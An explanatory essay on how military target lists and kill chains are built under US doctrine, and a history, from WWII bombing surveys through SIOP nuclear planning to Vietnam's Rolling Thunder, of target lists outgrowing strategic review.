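# Growing military target lists, faster kill chains and the loss of strategic review

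## How military target lists are made and where strategy is supposed to enter

Military targeting means choosing what to attack in a war, in what order and by what means. Its main product is a target list, the objects or people that a military has nominated or approved for attack, usually in order of priority. Each strike follows a kill chain, the steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders share this work, and software now does part of it.

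A target list lets a commander compare targets before bombing them, and a fast kill chain can let forces destroy a missile launcher before its crew fires. The risk is that striking targets becomes an end in itself. Analysts keep finding targets because that is their job, crews keep striking because the list is never empty, and the strikes continue at speed without anyone asking whether they serve the aim of the war. This problem goes back at least to the bombing campaigns of the Second World War.

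### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American targeting manual for all the armed services, gives a detailed public account of the six-phase procedure. A newer edition came out in September 2024, but instructors still teach the same six phases, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). The central figure is the joint force commander, the officer who commands the units of every service in an operation.

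1. Objectives. The commander turns guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense into military objectives and priorities, and approves measures for judging later whether the strikes worked.
2. Target development. Analysts study the enemy's systems, pick out possible targets and put them through a series of checks and lists.
3. Capabilities analysis. Planners match weapons, or non-lethal means such as jamming, to each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
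4. Commander's decision. The commander approves a prioritised list, and the heads of the air, land and sea components assign forces to it.
5. Execution. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Assessment. Intelligence and operations staff work out what the strikes achieved.

The phases overlap, and staff may work on several at once.

US doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. NATO's definition is broader and covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create a specific effect. The United States has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in alliance operations. Because the American definition ties a target to what it does, an enemy building with no function in the fight does not belong on the list.

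### One radar station, from nomination to damage report

Suppose that a commander wants aircraft to fly safely over an enemy coast, and that an early-warning radar stands on a headland there.

The commander's intelligence staff start with the whole air defence system, which includes the radar, missile sites, guns, airfields and command links. They estimate how soon losing this radar would weaken the system, how quickly the enemy could repair it, and how much of the gap neighbouring radars would cover. A radar whose coverage overlaps with others may hardly be worth bombing by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say a target's real importance lies in its relationship to the other targets in its system.

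If the radar still looks worthwhile, an analyst nominates it, which is the term for proposing an object or person for the target list. The analyst opens an electronic folder that holds the radar's location, its function and the intelligence behind both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out detailed rules for these folders. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the rules require analysts to explain, among other things, how the enemy's capability would suffer if the target stopped working and how the enemy would probably react. When the folder meets the standard, the radar joins a list of candidates.

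A target folder can be harder to correct than to create. Under the 2016 rules, only organisations with special permission could create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the military's shared intelligence database, and other users had to send them a change request. This guards against careless edits, but an analyst who notices that a radar site has closed may have to wait for someone else to update the record.

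The next step, which is optional in the 2018 doctrine, is vetting, a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The commander requests it for targets that carry a high risk of misidentification or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. If the dish on the headland might also guide airliners, the commander should request vetting. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate in Washington then gathers views from bodies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA to inform the commander, who does not have to follow them.

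The Joint Chiefs of Staff say vetting is optional because vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the risky cases. That is a fair argument, but it relies on somebody first suspecting that a target is risky, and a wrong record that looks routine raises no suspicion. The manual is also not quite consistent, since other passages describe vetting as though every planned target had gone through it. The 2026 syllabus lists vetting among the steps that students learn but does not say whether it is required.

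Next, a validation board or similar body checks that striking the target is lawful and serves the commander's objectives. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement at this stage, and later reviews the assignment of forces. If the radar passes validation, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the board attaches conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

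Staff also consult the no-strike list, which records protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that may not be attacked. Intelligence staff maintain this list, which is separate from the target lists. A clinic beside the radar station should appear on it, but the list protects the clinic only if someone has recorded it.

Validation only makes a radar eligible for attack. The air component must nominate it again, this time for a set period, usually the next day's schedule of missions. Staff merge the nominations from all components into one draft list in order of priority. The draft may hold more targets than the available forces can hit, so the staff draw a cut line to show which ones the force will probably reach. Meanwhile, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the theatre, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense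 or the President. Otherwise, the joint force commander or a delegate approves the list.

Before the aircraft take off, and again in flight, staff and crews are meant to confirm that the radar is where the record places it and that hitting it still contributes to the objectives. Checking again that a listed target is still what its record says is called revalidation. Records go out of date, and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, showed how terrible the consequences can be.

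Battle damage assessment, the estimate of what was hit and with what effect, comes in three reports. The first covers physical damage, such as whether a bomb hit a radar antenna, and is due within one to two hours of analysts receiving information. Within four to six hours they should add a judgement on function, since the radar may still work if a spare antenna is in use. A daily report then considers the whole air defence system. The unit that fired and the units that observed the strike supply the evidence, and an assessment cell chosen by the command makes the final assessment. The cell or the intelligence staff may recommend a second attack.

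### The two points of entry for strategy

Strategy should enter this process at the start, through the objectives, and at the end, when the assessment ought to change the list.

In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a logical chain of cause and effect from each strike to the strategic objective, and they warn staffs against "simply servicing a list of targets" or choosing targets because a particular weapon is available. The chain for the radar is short and easy to test. If it is destroyed, the enemy sees less and aircraft cross the coast more safely. An objective such as "weaken the regime's will" allows a much looser chain, which could justify striking almost any building.

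The process is weaker at feeding the results of strikes back into the plan. Suppose the force has wrecked ten radars and is still losing aircraft to mobile missile crews who never relied on them. After a good assessment, the remaining radars would come off the list or the commander would rethink the plan. The joint targeting coordination board, which the deputy commander normally chairs, is a forum for this. Its model agenda opens with progress towards the commander's objectives over the last 24 hours. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff also note that effects may take days, weeks or months to appear, so a daily meeting is poorly suited to judging them.

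When there is no damage report, analysts may predict the damage from the weapon's past performance, so a commander's estimate of progress can partly reflect what planners expected. When strikes fail to produce the desired effect, the standard advice is to attack again or try another method. Commanders are also warned that removing one target may make the whole list ineffective. This is sound advice about a connected system, but it also gives them an easy reason to keep targets on the list.

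The manual is also unclear about the scope of assessment. One passage extends it to the strategic level of war, but another stops battle damage assessment at the target system and places all other higher-order effects outside the assessment phase. On the narrower reading, staff would learn that the air defences had collapsed, but the cycle would not require anyone to ask whether the collapse had brought the war closer to its aim.

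That wider question is the subject of strategic review, which is a decision made above the level of single targets on whether the strikes as a whole serve the aim of the war and should continue. None of the cycle's six phases is called strategic review, and presidential approval of a sensitive target is no substitute because it settles only one strike. A president or senior commander can hold a strategic review outside the cycle, and the cycle can supply information for it. The lack of a named phase therefore does not prove that no review takes place, but it does mean that researchers have to look for evidence of one in each war.

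Careful work on individual targets does not remove the need for strategic review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a mission may hit the right target at the right time and still not achieve the objective. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, also highlighted a warning in the 2016 standards that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions".

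### Planned strikes and fleeting targets

The radar on the headland was a planned target, so staff had days or weeks to build its folder. The American military calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody selected in time for the current cycle, because they ranked too low or nobody knew they were there. It normally takes place within the current 24 hours and follows the sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess".

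The enemy might replace the wrecked station with a radar on a truck. A drone finds it by picking up emissions from a wood where there were none the day before. To fix it, operators turn other sensors on the wood, identify the vehicle, locate it exactly and estimate how long it will stay. They track it, and if they lose it they return to the earlier steps. In the step called "target", staff validate the truck against the commander's guidance, the law and the restricted and no-strike lists, select a weapon, estimate collateral damage and obtain a decision. A unit then engages, and observers make a first assessment of the result.

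This sequence sits inside the fifth phase of the larger cycle. Planned targets also go through it, but for them the steps mostly confirm earlier decisions. For the truck, the whole case has to be built while the truck is still in the wood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both kinds of targeting but accept that the file on a fleeting target may be less detailed. An aircraft that carries both the sensors and the weapon may complete nearly the whole sequence itself, with a much shorter approval process.

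The case for such speed is strongest for what the manual calls time-sensitive targets, such as a mobile ballistic missile or a ship bringing weapons of mass destruction towards the force. Delay in these cases can lead to more deaths than a hasty strike. Only the joint force commander may put a target in this class, and the remedy for haste is to settle as much as possible beforehand, including what qualifies, who may approve a strike and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Strategy therefore has to enter before the target appears, because validation checks whether a target fits the commander's guidance, not whether the guidance is sound.

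### What it means for a kill chain to run autonomously

People who say that a kill chain "runs autonomously" may mean that a machine acts without approval, or that routine drives the organisation. In the second case, officers still nominate, check and approve every strike, but staff find targets to fill the next day's schedule, and each approval looks reasonable compared with the one before.

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone activates it. One example is a drone that circles until it senses any radar and then dives on it. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve, as when software flags a truck in a wood and an officer authorises the strike. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, is a decision-support system.

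Most of the record concerns the organisation and its routines, even for recent wars in which AI helped to produce the targets, since people still approved the strikes. Their approval offers limited reassurance, because an officer who approves a long queue of recommendations at a few seconds each is formally in control, but it takes evidence to show whether he is reviewing anything.

### Four questions for the evidence

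The worry that target lists perpetuate themselves combines several claims. Some could be true while others are false, so it helps to test them separately.

A growing target list is weak evidence that targets are being added for reasons other than strategy, because a large enemy has many radars and better intelligence will find more of them. Stronger evidence would be commanders lowering the standard for a target once the good ones ran out, setting a number to reach each day, or looking for targets to keep aircraft busy.

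Judging whether more strikes bring better results requires comparing the results with the aim, rather than counting wrecked radars. In the invented case, that means measuring how safely aircraft cross the coast, but in a real war the aim is usually much harder to measure, such as whether a government gives way.

The reason for making vetting optional implies that the agencies can review only a limited number of targets, though more staff or better software might raise that limit. Useful evidence on whether review weakens as the number of targets rises would include the minutes reviewers spend on each target, the share they reject, the age of the records they rely on and the errors that reach the aircraft.

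Every step in the targeting process formally has someone responsible for it, but the commander relies on the board, the board on the folder, and the folder on a database entry that an analyst elsewhere may have written years earlier. This can make it hard to hold anyone to account. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, proposes that Congress use the phases of the targeting cycle to examine the American strikes on boats that began in September 2025. At each phase, Congress could check what intelligence the commanders had and what legal concerns their staff had raised. It would need the folders and approval records, which the military holds.

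## Bombing surveys and nuclear war plans, 1943 to 1991

Air planners in the Second World War had to choose among thousands of factories, railways and power stations, with little experience of judging which ones mattered. American officers divided the enemy economy into target systems, each a group of plants that supplied one essential product. In December 1942 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, set up a Committee of Operations Analysts to work out which German systems to bomb. Its members, who included lawyers, bankers and economists as well as officers, asked how few plants made most of the output, how large the stocks were, how fast the Germans could repair damage and how soon a shortage would affect the front. In March 1943 they advised damaging a few essential industries heavily rather than many lightly. That spring, the plan for a joint British and American offensive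 listed 76 targets in six systems, including submarine yards, aircraft plants, ball bearings and oil.

British crews flew mostly at night and could seldom hit an individual factory, so they bombed cities. In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that a ton of bombs on a built-up area would drive 100 to 200 people from their homes. A bomber that dropped 40 tons over its service life would therefore "dehouse" 4,000 to 8,000 people, and the whole force could dehouse about a third of the German population by the middle of 1943. Other government scientists thought his numbers were several times too high. They said less about his assumption that homelessness would break the nation's spirit, which he treated as hardly in doubt.

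British statisticians converted bomb damage into labour hours lost, and commanders kept tallies of tonnage dropped and acres destroyed. In December 1943 Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, told the Air Ministry that his Lancaster bombers could make German surrender inevitable by 1 April 1944, but Germany fought on for 13 months beyond that date.

### What the bombing survey found

In November 1944 the American Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey to establish what the bombing had achieved. Its staff of more than a thousand inspected damaged plants, collected German records and questioned officials. Their *Summary Report* on the European war, published in September 1945, gave little support to several of the original choices of target. The Americans lost many aircraft in the 1943 raids on ball-bearing plants, but the survey found no evidence that the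 raids had measurably affected essential war production. German aircraft output rose after heavy raids on the factories in early 1944, and the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Bombing cities made about 7.5 million people homeless and killed about 300,000 civilians. Morale fell, but people living under a police state kept going to work.

By contrast, sustained attacks on synthetic fuel plants, which began in May 1944, cut the plants' output of aviation petrol from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. Crews bombed the huge Leuna works 22 times and held it to about 9 per cent of capacity on average, so returning to the same target was sometimes right. Early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Red Army, but Soviet forces overran them because the tanks had no fuel. Attacks on railways and canals from September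 1944 cut the supply of coal to industry, and the survey's economists ranked these attacks as the most important single cause of Germany's economic collapse.

The survey concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe, although commanders might have used it better. Its evidence cannot fully separate the effects of bombing from those of the ground war, since the Red Army took Germany's Romanian oilfields in August 1944. But the investigators could trace how damage to oil plants and transport affected the front, which they could not do for destroyed homes.

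The American historian Michael Sherry argued in *The Rise of American Air Power* (1987) that officers and civilian experts concentrated on problems they could solve, such as accuracy, bomb loads and the spread of fire through a city. They gave far less thought to how the destruction would make a government surrender. In his account, they came to treat improvements in technique as progress in the war. Sherry called this "technological fanaticism", a drive to destroy that came from organisation and method more than from declared hatred.

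The bombing of Japan fits his argument well. American crews burned almost 16 square miles of Tokyo in one night in March 1945. By mid-June they had burned most of the largest cities and moved on to smaller ones. In all, they attacked 66 cities and destroyed about 40 per cent of their built-up area. The standard for choosing targets fell as the best targets ran out. His argument fits Europe in the spring of 1944 less well. General Dwight Eisenhower heard rival cases for bombing railways and oil plants, and chose railways because that would do most for the Normandy landings. This strategic review changed the target list. The commanders in the Pacific also had an aim, surrender without an invasion, but they had no good way to tell how much closer each burned city had brought them to it.

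### How the nuclear war plan turned guidance into targets

The habit of measuring a war by its output returned in Vietnam, but the American nuclear war plan is the clearest case of a target list growing beyond its guidance. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the air force's nuclear bombers, kept using the wartime ideas. In 2015 the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that obtains declassified documents, published a SAC study from June 1956 that listed more than 1,100 airfields and more than 1,200 cities from East Germany to China. Moscow had 179 aimpoints, and the installations there included a penicillin factory. The planners listed "population" as a target in every city, probably a legacy of the older theory that frightened civilians would force their government to give in. The American stockpile grew from about 2,400 weapons in 1955 to 22,229 in 1961.

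The armed services planned their nuclear strikes separately, and the same target often appeared in several plans. In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a single plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), to end the duplication. In *The Creation of SIOP-62*, Burr (2004) used declassified memoranda to reconstruct how officials made the first version, which took effect in April 1961.

The process began with broad guidance. In November 1958 Eisenhower had told his advisers that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and he asked for the targets whose loss would paralyse the Soviet Union most efficiently. A study group recommended an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets, which he accepted despite his worry about excessive destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then wrote a targeting policy that covered nuclear forces, military and government control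 centres, and cities with their industry. The final text left planners to rank the targets.

Later presidents kept this chain. *Strategic Weapons* (1991), an unclassified account by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes each step. The president issued a generally broad directive, which the Secretary of Defense expanded into a paper of about 15 pages. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs added an annex of about 250 pages. A planning staff in Omaha then chose the installations to target and the weapon for each one.

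General Thomas Power, who commanded Strategic Air Command (SAC), also directed the planning staff, and air force personnel held 129 of its 186 posts. SAC's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how the staff prepared the second plan, which took effect in August 1962. The staff started with a list of about 12,000 installations in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, kept those of strategic significance, and weighted each by its value. Computers then grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and found the smallest number of aimpoints that would meet the damage requirement.

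The damage requirement did much to determine the size of the attack. The Joint Chiefs asked for a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to nuclear targets. By 1964 the figure was 95 per cent for the highest priorities and still 90 for other targets, according to a Joint Staff review from that year cited in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). The reviewers described 90 per cent as highly desirable and probably attainable with the available forces, which tied the standard to the size of the arsenal. The declassified record does not explain why American aims required 95 per cent.

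The planners also counted only blast damage, not fire or radiation. Their rules required three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had wrecked with one 22-kiloton bomb. They counted a weapon that missed its aimpoint as doing no damage, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, pointed out that the misses would kill a great many people.

### How a damage requirement multiplies weapons

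Suppose that each weapon has a probability *p* of reaching its target and destroying it, and that weapons succeed or fail independently. The chance that all *n* weapons fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability *D* that at least one succeeds is:

*D* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In October 1960 the planners gave a bomber or missile on alert a 74.5 per cent chance of reaching its target. If that chance is rounded to 75 per cent and every weapon that arrives destroys its target, one weapon gives a 75 per cent chance of destruction, two give about 94 per cent, three about 98 per cent and four more than 99 per cent. Planners would therefore need one weapon per target to meet a requirement of 70 per cent, two for 90 per cent, three for 95 per cent and four for 99 per cent.

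Raising the standard from 90 to 95 per cent for 1,000 targets means 1,000 more weapons, which would destroy only about 47 more targets on average. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave the same ratios to the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, in February 1961. York told him that lowering the standard from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99 per cent would double it. McNamara thought the fallout could be "fantastic", because if planners send four weapons to make sure that one arrives, several will usually arrive.

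The real plan had a similar ratio. A full pre-emptive strike under the first SIOP would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets, about three for each. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reported that the policy called for at least a 75 per cent assurance that the required weapons would be delivered, but the staff's plan averaged 85 per cent. In the second plan, the planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

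Each Soviet missile site that intelligence officers found went on the target list and raised the number of warheads the Pentagon said it needed. The weapons available also influenced the choice of targets. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1961 briefing for President Kennedy, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*, the chairman presented the SIOP as the "optimum employment" of American atomic forces in the initial attack. General George Decker, the army's chief of staff, objected that such a plan reflected whatever forces were available, and he wanted one based on more precise objectives.

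Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1962, later said that overkill raised SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. He was a naval officer describing a rival service, so his account of its motives needs some caution. But the army, two theatre commanders and the president's science adviser also thought the damage criteria were excessive. GAO, by contrast, called the link between targeting and weapons requirements indirect and said the targeting process was mainly a way of deciding how to use existing weapons, but its auditors had no access to the policy documents or the detailed plans.

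### The case for a long list

Planners had a serious reason to assign more weapons than a peacetime calculation suggests, because they could not know which ones would survive a Soviet attack. If the attack destroyed half of them at random before launch, *p* in the example would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and meeting a 90 per cent requirement would take five weapons per target instead of two. When the planning staff tested the first SIOP by computer, they found that enemy action would reduce the force before launch more than any other factor. General Nathan Twining, who chaired the Joint Chiefs when they began work on the plan, thought prevailing in a general war mattered so much that any error should be on the safe side.

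George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, found a weakness in this reasoning. The planners used the same target list for a first strike and for retaliation. When retaliating, they would send as many as five weapons to a bomber base or missile site that the enemy might already have emptied. Uncertainty about which American weapons would survive an attack justified assigning extra weapons to a target, but not keeping every target on the list.

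Even the large plan could not guarantee the safety of the United States. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports the Joint Chiefs' estimate that a pre-emptive strike would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic attack forces. Burke had already argued that no pre-emptive attack would prevent serious damage to the United States, though a planner could instead read the 42 per cent figure as a reason to buy more weapons.

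The other main defence of long target lists is deterrence. A Soviet leader might have accepted losing cities but not his army, his nuclear forces and his means of control. If so, a long list of military and leadership targets would deter him better than a short list of cities. The Reagan administration's guidance in the early 1980s followed this logic. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) describes a requirement that the United States be able to "prevail" even in a protracted nuclear war. Such ambitious guidance requires many targets, so planners were not solely to blame for the length of the list.

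McKinzie and his co-authors, who worked for an environmental group that favours disarmament, also simulated an attack on Russian cities with 192 submarine warheads and estimated more than 50 million casualties. If the threat of mass casualties was enough to deter, their result makes it hard to argue that deterrence needed thousands of targets, but it cannot show what would have deterred Soviet leaders in a crisis. After Kistiakowsky briefed him on the SIOP in November 1960, Eisenhower said that the plan frightened the devil out of him and that he wanted to reduce it to what deterrence required.

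### Why the early reviews changed so little

Eisenhower had two months left in office. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs went to Omaha for briefings on 1 December 1960, and about a week later the chiefs approved the plan. Kistiakowsky himself advised putting it into effect as the best anyone could expect in the circumstances.

In 1961 the Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives on the planning staff complained that the target system was too large and the plan too destructive, but Power saw no need to overhaul the method. That August he received the results of a navy war game that tested the SIOP. He rejected its conclusions, complained that civilian organisations had seen secret material, stopped his own staff's manual war games and had the information destroyed. The Joint Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from games that used current plans. Secrecy had a real purpose,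 but it also reduced the number of people who could check the planners' assumptions.

The planners also defended the plan by claiming that it worked only as a whole. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out if China was not fighting. In the journalist Fred Kaplan's account, which Burr retells, Power replied that he hoped nobody would think of it because it would "really screw up the plan".

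The second SIOP gave McNamara more choice. It had five attack options and let a president withhold strikes on particular countries, but it kept the high damage requirements. McNamara said years later that he and the president could have improvised a smaller attack, but admitted that he never changed the plan to include realistic alternatives. Documents released by the National Security Archive show that the five major options were still in place under President Nixon, who was appalled by their scale. In 1969 the smallest would still have sent about 1,750 weapons against Soviet nuclear forces. The limited options Nixon asked for became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. For two decades civilian leaders asked mainly for more options, which planners could supply without taking many targets off the list.

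The 1964 review shows how far the targets could be cut. The guidance called for destroying 50 Chinese cities and 70 per cent of industrial floor space. The Joint Staff calculated that each weapon used beyond the top 30 cities would achieve much less. They proposed destroying 30 cities and 50 per cent of floor space, and judged that this would still end China's existence as a viable nation.

### How large the target base became

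The government has never declassified any version of the SIOP. Figures for its size come from related documents, officials and outside analysts, who do not always count the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1,043 | Aimpoints in the first SIOP | Burr |
| About 1962 | 12,000 | Installations in the inventory of possible targets | Strategic Air Command |
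| Mid-1980s | 16,000 | Targets in the SIOP | Kristensen |
| Before the 1989–91 cuts | 8,500 | Soviet bloc targets | Los Angeles Times |
| 1991 | 7,000 | Targets in the SIOP | Kristensen |
| 2001 | 2,500–3,000 | Targets in the SIOP | Kristensen |

The last four rows come from Kristensen's *The Matrix of Deterrence* (2001), a study of declassified planning papers, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, which relied on unnamed officials. One aimpoint can cover several installations, so the 1960 figure is not directly comparable with the later ones. A total of 12,500 targets is sometimes cited for 1991, but it matches neither source. The evidence for a steep fall between the mid-1980s and 2001 is stronger than the evidence for any single total.

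### The review of 1989 to 1991

The cuts resulted from a review that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs began in November 1989 at the request of military leaders. One former senior officer told the Los Angeles Times that American strategic forces had "taken on a life of their own". Franklin Miller, a civilian official in the Pentagon's policy office, led a small team that compared the targets with the guidance and finished in May 1991. General Lee Butler had pressed for reform as the Joint Chiefs' director of strategic plans, and he took command of SAC early in 1991. He promised a "sanity check" of every proposed target and every weapon assigned to it.

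The team found targets that were hard to connect with any presidential purpose. A former Pentagon official complained that planners seemed to have aimed at almost every telephone pole and rural Communist Party headquarters. The doubtful targets included unmanned reserve command posts and spare airstrips. The rules allowed four or more weapons on a single underground command centre and set damage requirements higher than necessary.

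About 1,000 of the targets removed were in eastern Europe, including Bulgarian steel mills and Czechoslovak tank factories, and the rest were in the Soviet Union. Early reports put the total cut at between 1,000 and more than 2,000, while *The Phoenix Study*, an account of SAC's last study of its forces, gives 2,500. SAC's planning example in that study used 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints, so each aimpoint removed could save two and a half warheads.

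The end of the Cold War made all this much easier, because Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe, budgets were shrinking and an arms treaty was about to limit the arsenal. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Pentagon had removed more than a third of its nuclear targets since 1989, but that only about 10 per cent had gone because of the Soviet withdrawal and the collapse of the Warsaw Pact. The rest came from officials interpreting presidential guidance more realistically and recognising that nuclear explosions do damage well beyond the immediate blast, as Burke and Kistiakowsky had pointed out in 1960. On those figures, more than two-thirds of the reduction came from correcting how planners had read their guidance and estimated damage.

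Unlike Kistiakowsky, Miller's team had about 18 months, a defence secretary willing to study the details, and support from senior officers, including the general who would run the next plan. They also asked whether each target followed from the guidance, while earlier reviewers had mostly asked for more options. They did not reconsider the arsenal's basic purpose. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) found that the fundamental objectives of nuclear deterrence policy stayed largely the same after 1991, while the number and categories of targets changed.

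The planners kept much of their influence after the review. US Strategic Command replaced SAC in June 1992, and in a 1993 study its staff compared nine possible nuclear forces. They used the force the command already preferred as the standard, penalized the alternatives for any capability they lacked compared with it, and concluded that the preferred force was the best.

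## Vietnam: counting trucks and bodies, 1965 to 1973

Unlike American nuclear planners, whose targets were never tested in a war, commanders in Vietnam could study the results of their strikes for eight years. From March 1965 until late 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to reduce the flow of men and supplies to the communist forces in South Vietnam, and to persuade the northern government in Hanoi to give up the war.

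### A target list approved at the White House

In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed a list of 94 targets in North Vietnam, including airfields, bridges, barracks and supply dumps. The country was mostly agricultural, and the Chiefs found only eight industrial installations worth listing, according to *The Air War in North Vietnam*, part of the Pentagon Papers. By the end of 1965 they had lowered their standards and more than doubled the number of important targets. Even then they could list only 24 industrial installations, 18 of them power plants that mattered as much for street lights and water pumps as for factories.

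Johnson released the targets a few at a time. In mid-March 1965 the campaign consisted of one mission a week over the southern part of the country, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*. He and his senior advisers often discussed the next targets over lunch on Tuesdays. At one of these lunches in March 1966, he postponed strikes on oil depots, which crews bombed on 29 June. In February 1967 he approved attacks on a steelworks and the mining of inland waterways. In April crews hit two power plants in the port of Haiphong and two fighter airfields for the first time. In August 1967 McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that the president had authorised 302 of the 359 targets the Chiefs then recommended.

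Approving each target helped Johnson limit the risk of a wider war. In a remark quoted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder*, he explained that if China threatened to retaliate, he would have time to ease off the bombing. But he could weigh the risk of bombing one oil depot without deciding whether destroying every depot would make Hanoi stop fighting.

Some officials did raise that wider question. In January 1966 George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned that sustained bombing would acquire "a life of its own" and keep escalating. Johnson resumed the bombing that month after a 37-day pause. In April the White House began a general policy review, and officials spent much of the month drafting options, but the review lapsed without a decision. Requests for new targets kept arriving and needed an answer, but nothing required the president to decide whether the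 campaign was working, so leaders could review every target without reviewing the strategy.

### What the scientists and the CIA found

After 14 weeks of bombing, Admiral Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Joint Chiefs in *Rolling Thunder Program* that any assessment of whether the campaign was achieving its fundamental purpose had to be inconclusive. He worried more about underrating the bombing than exaggerating it. Time's *Pentagon Papers* reported that the CIA's director, John McCone, had already warned in April 1965 that the strikes had, if anything, hardened Hanoi's attitude.

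In the summer of 1966 McNamara asked JASON, a group of university scientists who advised the government, to study the war. Four scientists had offered to organise the work, including George Kistiakowsky, who had criticised the nuclear war plan under Eisenhower. At the end of August the group reported that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting in the South at its current level.

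The scientists based this conclusion on how little North Vietnam produced and how little its forces needed. The Soviet Union and China supplied most of its weapons. American analysts put the bomb damage at about $86 million by mid-July 1966, while Hanoi had received an estimated $250 million to $400 million in aid in 1965 alone. According to the Pentagon Papers, its forces in the South needed a few tons of supplies a day from the North, which a handful of trucks could carry.

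The JASON group also found that officials tabulated bomb damage in the North and assessed the war in the South separately, and had no adequate way to connect the two. The group saw no firm basis for deciding whether any feasible amount of bombing would achieve the aims. The military had its own objection to separate assessments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *An Evaluation of the Effects of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* argued that all operations in the region formed a single war, so nobody could properly judge the bombing by itself.

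CIA analysts were less uniformly critical of the bombing. In March 1966 they judged that crews would have to hit the simple roads of southern North Vietnam again every three days, and that a lasting blockade there was probably impossible that year. But they wanted heavier attacks further north, because the bombing rules shielded almost 80 per cent of the country's small modern industry. The CIA paper *The Role of Airstrikes in Attaining US Objectives in North Vietnam* predicted that a stronger campaign would make supplies much more expensive to move.

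The oil strikes tested both sides' arguments. The Joint Chiefs had argued that no other single target system would do more damage to North Vietnam's ability to move supplies, and Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow cited the success of oil attacks against Germany. In the first month crews destroyed about 70 per cent of the bulk storage capacity, but by September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency could find no sign of a fuel shortage. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972) explains that tankers unloaded onto barges and workers spread the fuel around the country in drums. North Vietnam also needed far less fuel than Germany had needed for its tanks and aircraft.

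Many airmen blamed the poor results on political restrictions. Parks (1982) argued that these limits kept crews away from the places where supplies built up, so they bombed bridges for lack of better targets. The foreword to *Gradual Failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), the air force's official history of the first two years, also links the results to the many restraints. The JASON scientists had considered this objection and thought that wider bombing and mined harbours would add to Hanoi's burden but probably not stop the small flow of supplies it needed. Their argument was strongest while the communists fought mainly as light infantry, and weaker in 1972, when Hanoi sent tanks and heavy artillery south and its forces used far more fuel and ammunition.

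The findings changed McNamara's mind but had less effect on the campaign. In October 1966 he advised Johnson to hold the bombing steady. Johnson agreed in November, but within four months he was approving new kinds of targets again. A second JASON study, in December 1967, found that North Vietnam had become a stronger military power than before the bombing.

### How Igloo White worked

The JASON scientists had also proposed guarding the Ho Chi Minh Trail with sensors and mines as an alternative to bombing the North. The Trail was a network of jungle roads and paths through Laos that carried supplies to the South. The sensor system, called Operation Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. It was an early sensor-to-shooter pipeline, a set of data links and software that carries detections from sensors to the unit that fires.

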